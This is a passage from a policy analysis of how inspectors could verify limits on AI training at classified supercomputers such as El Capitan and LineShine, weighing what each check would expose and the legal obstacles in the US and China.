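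The system weakened in the 1990s as computers became cheaper and the United States relaxed its rules. Companies could sell mid-range machines to civilian customers in Russia and China without a licence, and so without resident monitors. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers to the Russian weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, and an IBM machine reached another Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16. The purchases became public when Russia's atomic energy minister boasted of them. IBM's Russian subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million. In 1997 American officials learned that a Sun Microsystems computer sold for civilian use was at a military institute in Changsha, and China sent it back.

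Congress responded by requiring officials to visit exported machines after delivery. The General Accounting Office, its audit agency, reported in 1998 that these visits could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it, and that China had not allowed them. So the known failures involved machines that weren't closely monitored, which supports keeping a complete register and stationing inspectors on site. These failures don't show that resident inspectors could have caught a skilled user who mislabelled a job.

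Frontier, with 9,408 nodes and users from many institutions, would be harder to watch than the Delhi Cray. India also needed an American company for spare parts and repairs, so the United States could make the Cray nearly useless if India broke the conditions. Inspectors under an AI agreement would lack that leverage over El Capitan, whose chips come from an American company, or LineShine, which runs on Chinese ones.

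## What inspection would expose at classified and sovereign sites

The American staff who watched India's Cray were unlikely to learn military secrets from it, because it mainly forecast the weather. Inspectors at Lawrence Livermore would monitor a machine that simulates nuclear warheads, and in China they might ask to see machines whose owners publish almost nothing about them. Measurements that could uncover hidden AI training could also expose some of the other work these machines do.

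### Open, classified and undisclosed machines

The operators of Frontier and JUPITER publish detailed descriptions of their hardware, and many users publish their results. Inspection could still expose unfinished research, companies' designs or medical data. Little of this information would matter to national security, but inspectors would need strict confidentiality rules to protect it.

El Capitan's hardware is public too. The June list from TOP500 (2026) gives its processors, network and power draw of 29.7 megawatts. Only its work is secret, so inspectors would expose little by counting the chips, but perhaps a lot by watching them run.

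Even the hardware of several Chinese machines is obscure. According to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), China took first place in the TOP500 in 2010 and traded it with the United States and Japan for years, but stopped submitting systems in 2023 after years of American export controls. Outsiders know about its other exascale machines mainly from scientific papers, which rarely give full specifications.

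LineShine's appearance in June 2026 surprised analysts more because China wanted the recognition than because of the machine's speed. Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500 ranking, inspected it. His hosts told him that it had no government funding, so its designers felt free to submit it, according to World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. The funding claim is hard to check. The machine is in a national centre, and its chief designer directs two such centres, in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Shenzhen Government Online (2026). TOP500 received no other big Chinese system for the November list, so LineShine may be an exception rather than the start of a more open policy.

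Even LineShine is only partly public. Dongarra describes its nodes, network, power use and applications, but notes that the processor's manufacturer and fabrication process are undisclosed. The United States probably has unlisted machines as well. Andrew Rohl, director of Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, says that supercomputers at top defence facilities are often absent from the global ranking (Liu, 2026, *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*).

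### What each check could reveal

Researchers who design verification methods acknowledge the danger in general terms. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, and Scher and colleagues want methods that prevent inspectors from learning military secrets stored on the chips. Any account of how this would apply to a weapons laboratory is mostly inference from what each method measures.

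| Check | What it could expose at a weapons laboratory | Basis for the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running declared jobs | Weapons codes, warhead designs, data on materials | Inspectors would need the code and inputs |
| Scheduler records | Job sizes, timing, number of active users | The records contain this; its military meaning is inference |
| Power sensors | Which program is running | Experiments on other machines |
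| Network taps | Simulation data, or traffic patterns if the data are encrypted | The taps would copy the traffic |
| Cameras and resident inspectors | Guards, doors, cable routes, cooling equipment | Inference |
| Monitoring built into chips | Potentially everything the chip processes | Chips with full access to the workload |

Re-running jobs is the most dangerous check for the host. A saved state from a warhead simulation contains the shape, density and temperature of each part at one moment. Anyone who could re-run the job could read much of the design from that state.

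Job sizes alone would reveal much less, but a rival could still use them to estimate the finest detail the laboratory can simulate. Each El Capitan node has 512 GB of memory, so a job on 2,000 nodes can hold about one petabyte. If a simulation needed one kilobyte for each cell of its grid, the grid could have at most a trillion cells, or 10,000 along each side of a cube.

The timing of jobs might reveal the pace of weapons work. If the number of large jobs jumped just after technicians had taken sample warheads apart, a foreign analyst might suspect that the technicians had found a fault. The analyst couldn't be sure, since a software error or an approaching deadline could also cause a jump.

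Power sensors present a more basic difficulty, because a sensor that can tell training from simulation may also be able to tell one weapons code from another. Copos and Peisert recognised several scientific programs from the current drawn by a rack of computers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the energy per operation depends on the values being multiplied, so a power trace in principle carries some information about the data. But reconstructing a warhead design from the combined draw of thousands of chips would be far harder than recognising a program.

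Inspection could also help an attacker. El Capitan's general network layout is public, but a hacker could use details of its connections to storage and to other classified systems, and a saboteur could use the locations of its cooling and power lines. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some exposure of this kind under the 1991 START I treaty, when they exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

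Monitoring built into the chips might be the hardest method for a weapons laboratory to accept. The MIRI draft lists as one possible method a remote switch that would let the executive council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. The council acts by consensus, so China could not lawfully switch off El Capitan alone, but a hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

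### American law

The United States classifies information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data from the moment it is created, unless the government has declassified it. The results of a warhead simulation are therefore secret as soon as El Capitan produces them. The Atomic Energy Act allows the president to share Restricted Data with another country to verify a treaty, but only under a formal agreement for cooperation. It is hard to imagine a president using this power to show China a weapons code.

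Congress has also barred the energy secretary from letting the IAEA inspect a nuclear weapons laboratory until the secretary certifies that Restricted Data will be protected, according to the 2018 text of the US Code's *Prohibition on international inspections of Department of Energy facilities*. The provision names only the IAEA, so it would not automatically apply to a new AI inspectorate, but Congress would probably demand a similar guarantee.

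Since 15 April 2025, US law has barred nationals of certain countries, including China, from facilities that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the weapons laboratories. The American Institute of Physics lists exceptions for US citizens, permanent residents and people involved in certain nonproliferation or counterterrorism efforts, but an AI inspector from one of those countries might not fit any of them.

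The energy secretary can waive the ban for individuals. The US Code requires, among other conditions, that a background review has found no previously unreported ties to the military or intelligence services of the person's country. A Chinese official who declared such ties could still meet this condition. But the secretary would have to decide case by case, which is awkward for a permanent inspection team whose members rotate. Congress also allowed the department to divide facilities that do both security work and basic research, so that the ban covers only part of a site.

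Congress could loosen these rules when it approved an agreement, but it has been tightening them. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 adds restrictions on nationals of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia at Energy Department facilities, according to The Washington Times (2025). AIP reports that the Biden administration objected to an earlier proposal for a ban because it would severely limit contact with Chinese and Russian experts on nonproliferation. Vote Smart's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2024* records a speech in Congress by someone "stunned" by reports that officials had invited Russians and Chinese to observe nuclear experiments.

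Congress has treated the laboratories' open computers as sensitive before. From November 1999 to October 2000, it barred citizens of "sensitive" countries from visiting Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. The ban also covered the laboratories' computers, including unclassified systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000).

### Chinese law and the Entity List

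China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers defence and parts of science and technology. Its 2021 Data Security Law prohibits organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and sets stricter rules for data that the authorities consider important to national security. An AI inspectorate is not obviously a law-enforcement body, but a chip register or a year of job records from a national centre could still count as important data or even a state secret.

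These laws are probably less of an obstacle than the American ones, because the government that signed the agreement would also control the approvals. But American export policy gives Beijing reasons to refuse them.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters may supply with controlled items only under licence. American officials have used it repeatedly against Chinese supercomputing:

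- In 2015 they acted against the National University of Defense Technology, which built the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 machines. The Federal Register (2015) describes both as believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities.
- In 2019 they listed other developers of exascale machines. One was the computer manufacturer Sugon, which had publicly acknowledged military customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019).
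- In 2020 they added ten affiliates of the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, as the Federal Register (2020) records.
- In 2021 they added seven organisations, including the national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) states that the seven organisations support China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't specify what each one did or give the evidence. The legal standard is only reasonable cause to believe, so the listing is weak evidence of what any one centre runs.

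The listing would still complicate an inspection of LineShine. "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" is one of the Shenzhen centre's listed aliases, and a company with that name built the machine. American suppliers need a licence to send the centre anything covered by the export regulations, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The licence requirement could apply to American-made power meters and network taps, in which case the US government would have to change its own rules before its inspectors could install them.

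China also has reason to fear how the United States would use the results. The MIRI draft requires a register with the type of each chip and, where available, its serial number. For LineShine, such a register could help American officials find out who made the processors, which Dongarra could not report. If inspectors identified the factory, the United States could target it with new export rules. Jimmy Goodrich, a policy researcher at the University of California, has already called for stronger controls on China's access to CPUs and their manufacture.

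Recent policy has not built much trust. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for managed access because its negotiators expected inspectors to visit military and commercial sites with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present. It may also limit inspectors to a sample of buildings, which they choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question by other means.

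Some of this would work well at a supercomputer. The laboratory could cover screens and labels while inspectors picked cabinets at random and counted the chips inside. This would make the inspectors fairly confident about the hardware while revealing almost nothing about the laboratory's programs. But they wouldn't know what the chips were doing. A chemical plant may log off its computers during an inspection, whereas AI inspectors need to examine the computer itself.

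The convention also lets a host delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country, which is long enough for El Capitan to finish six training runs of 10^24 FLOP at 35% of peak. A laboratory could copy a trained model to another device and erase the original, whereas chemical production often leaves traces that inspectors can sample.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for managed access, and governments have rehearsed them, but no party has ever requested a challenge inspection. The American law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Congress could insist that the president have the same power under an AI agreement.

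### Monitoring from outside the building

A laboratory could keep inspectors out of the building and let them monitor only its perimeter. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to do this at certain missile factories for thirteen years. Inspectors could weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them, but could not go inside. This worked because the missiles were too large to leave unnoticed. Inspectors at the perimeter could miss a trained language model, because one with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

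A perimeter would be more useful for spotting new hardware, since cabinets of chips are bulky. Inspectors could also meter the building's electricity supply. A meter that recorded only monthly totals would reveal almost nothing about the laboratory's work, but it would also miss a violation. An 18-hour run to 10^24 FLOP on El Capitan, at 29.7 megawatts, would use about 530 megawatt-hours, or 0.2% of what the machine would use in a year at that power.

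Frequent readings could reveal the pattern of a training run, but they would also record that of weapons simulations. Scher and colleagues expect perimeter measurements to give only "some clues". For reasonable assurance, they would probably combine these measurements with methods used inside the site, such as cameras, resident inspectors or on-chip mechanisms.

Inspectors could also monitor the data that cross the perimeter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but normally can't be used to reconstruct them. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they can choose some at random and ask the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks the data against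 the hashes and the declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

This approach suits a company that serves a chatbot to outside customers. The gateway makes it harder to get the results of secret training out unnoticed, but doesn't directly prevent the training. At a weapons laboratory, the people who wanted the model might work inside the perimeter, so the results would never have to cross it. The laboratory would also have to send secret data to the checking facility whenever inspectors selected them. The gateway is only a design so far, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

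### Sensors both sides have examined

If sensors have to go inside, the host needs to know that they don't transmit secrets, and the inspectors need to know that the host hasn't rigged them. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides vet before use. One common approach in warhead verification research is to build several identical copies and take some apart, chosen at random. Suppose one side supplies ten sensors, and the other dismantles five and installs the rest. If the supplier has altered one sensor, that sensor has a 50% chance of escaping examination. If the supplier has altered five, the chance that all of them escape is one in 252, or 0.4%.

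The calculation assumes that dismantling a sensor reveals the alteration. A simple meter may be easy to check, but a modern processor can contain changes too small for a normal inspection to find. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concludes no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their gateway therefore avoids processors that both sides must trust. The host receives an optical copy of everything sent to the inspectors and can verify that it contains only the expected hashes.

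Older technology may also help. Princeton researchers built a prototype radiation detector for warhead inspections around a 1970s processor, partly because the chip's designers could hardly have planned for this use. A building meter that takes two readings a second produces so little data that an equally simple processor might be able to analyse it.

Joint examination protects against hidden transmitters and false readings, but inspectors would still learn just as much from the genuine readings. For example, a trustworthy power sensor would still reveal the timing of the laboratory's work. Simple meters could be ready fairly soon, while network taps and tamper-proof enclosures need more development and testing.

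### Yes-or-no answers

Warhead verification research offers a way to limit the readings that inspectors see. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a warhead can measure its radiation, but the full spectrum would reveal secrets about the design. Researchers therefore put the detector behind an information barrier, a sealed system that analyses the measurement and shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems between 1996 and 2002. Britain and Norway later built and tested prototypes, but no treaty has yet relied on an information barrier.

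For El Capitan, a sealed box could analyse the power readings and report once a day whether they contained signs of a large training run. Two 16-bit readings a second amount to about 2.8 million bits a day, but inspectors would receive only one bit, the yes-or-no answer. This would hide the size and timing of individual jobs, provided that the parties fixed the question in advance. If inspectors could keep changing the question, they could gradually piece together what the laboratory was doing.

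The remaining confidence depends on the classifier's accuracy, which nobody has established for a machine that mainly runs physics simulations. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day would give a 31% chance of at least one false red light in a year, and a rate of 1% a day would give a 97% chance.

Inspectors could settle an alarm on Frontier by examining the code, but at Livermore they would have only the alarm itself. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear nonproliferation. A weapons laboratory's refusal would be weak evidence, because such a laboratory has good reason to refuse even when it has done nothing wrong.

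A classifier that compares jobs with recordings of permitted work would also rely on recordings that inspectors couldn't verify, because they can't look at the weapons codes being recorded. The laboratory could run AI training during the recording session, and the box would then accept AI training as permitted work. Warhead verification has a similar problem when it needs a genuine warhead as a reference, since the host could supply a fake.

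### Tuolumne as a reference

Livermore has an unclassified sister machine to El Capitan, Tuolumne, with the same MI300A chips, the same type of network and 1,152 nodes, about a tenth as many. Inspectors could use it to test their sensors, record the power patterns of open physics codes and learn what training looks like on these chips. The laboratory would not have to reveal anything about El Capitan's jobs.

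Inspectors would learn about El Capitan only indirectly from Tuolumne. A classifier that worked well on Tuolumne would probably work better on El Capitan than one developed on NVIDIA chips. But inspectors still couldn't know how closely the weapons codes resembled the open ones, or whether the patterns the classifier relied on would look the same on ten times as many nodes. Tuolumne would also need monitoring, since at 35% of peak it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

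Tuolumne already exists, so this option could start sooner than most. But it stands at a weapons laboratory, and Chinese inspectors could enter only with a waiver or if the Energy Department treated that part of the site as separate. A security flaw they found in Tuolumne might also affect El Capitan.

LineShine could serve as a reference for any other machines with LX2 processors that China may have, but it would be of little use for machines with different chips.

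### American and Chinese inspectors

The inspectors' nationalities also matter, because an international team could include people from dozens of countries, and some of what they saw might help a government that wanted its own nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States and China to help non-nuclear states acquire them. Bilateral inspections would avoid this problem because both countries already have nuclear weapons. They would also give each government findings from its own staff, which it would probably trust more than an international report.

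With bilateral inspection, any secrets the inspectors learned would go straight to the country's main rival. The method doesn't itself protect secrets, so the parties would have to combine it with managed access or information barriers. Germany or Japan would have to rely on the United States and China, which might both prefer to keep a violation quiet. Bilateral inspection is well established between Washington and Moscow, which carried out hundreds of inspections under START I, but Washington and Beijing have no comparable experience.

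The MIRI draft combines both models. It has an international technical body, but the United States and China also verify compliance themselves. At weapons laboratories, the parties could allow physical access only to American and Chinese inspectors and give other members only the conclusions.

### Unequal secrets

The MIRI draft's two criteria for lighter checks, a site's sensitivity and a low likelihood of AI work, may conflict at a weapons laboratory. According to AGORA, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* lets the NNSA use its resources to support national security AI programmes outside the Energy Department, provided it recovers the full cost. If such work grows, El Capitan will need closer checks, but its weapons work will remain as sensitive. The draft doesn't specify which criterion should prevail.

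Scher and colleagues admit that lighter checks for some sites could also look unfair. For example, Jülich might have to accept resident inspectors at JUPITER, while Livermore, with nearly twice the AI capacity, would be checked using only a sealed box and a light.

Identical rules would also affect the United States and China differently. The United States would reveal little by registering El Capitan, whose specifications are public, but letting Chinese inspectors into the laboratory would be a big risk. China might accept visitors at LineShine fairly easily, since Dongarra has already been there, but registering its undisclosed machines would reveal capabilities it has kept quiet for years.

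Each government would also have an incentive to label ordinary machines as sensitive. The United States could hardly object if China did this with LineShine, because the Shenzhen centre is on the US Entity List for allegedly supporting military or weapons programmes.

An equal allowance would limit this. Each side could, for instance, put machines with a combined capacity of 45,000 H100-equivalents under the lighter checks. El Capitan would use almost the whole American allowance, so the intelligence agencies' large computers would get the normal checks. LineShine has about 11,000 H100-equivalents in FP16, which would leave China room for three more machines of that size. If the parties measured the allowance in FP64 instead, LineShine would use about as much of it as El Capitan. Either way, the allowance would cover only declared machines, so China would have to disclose its unlisted systems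 to get the lighter checks for them.
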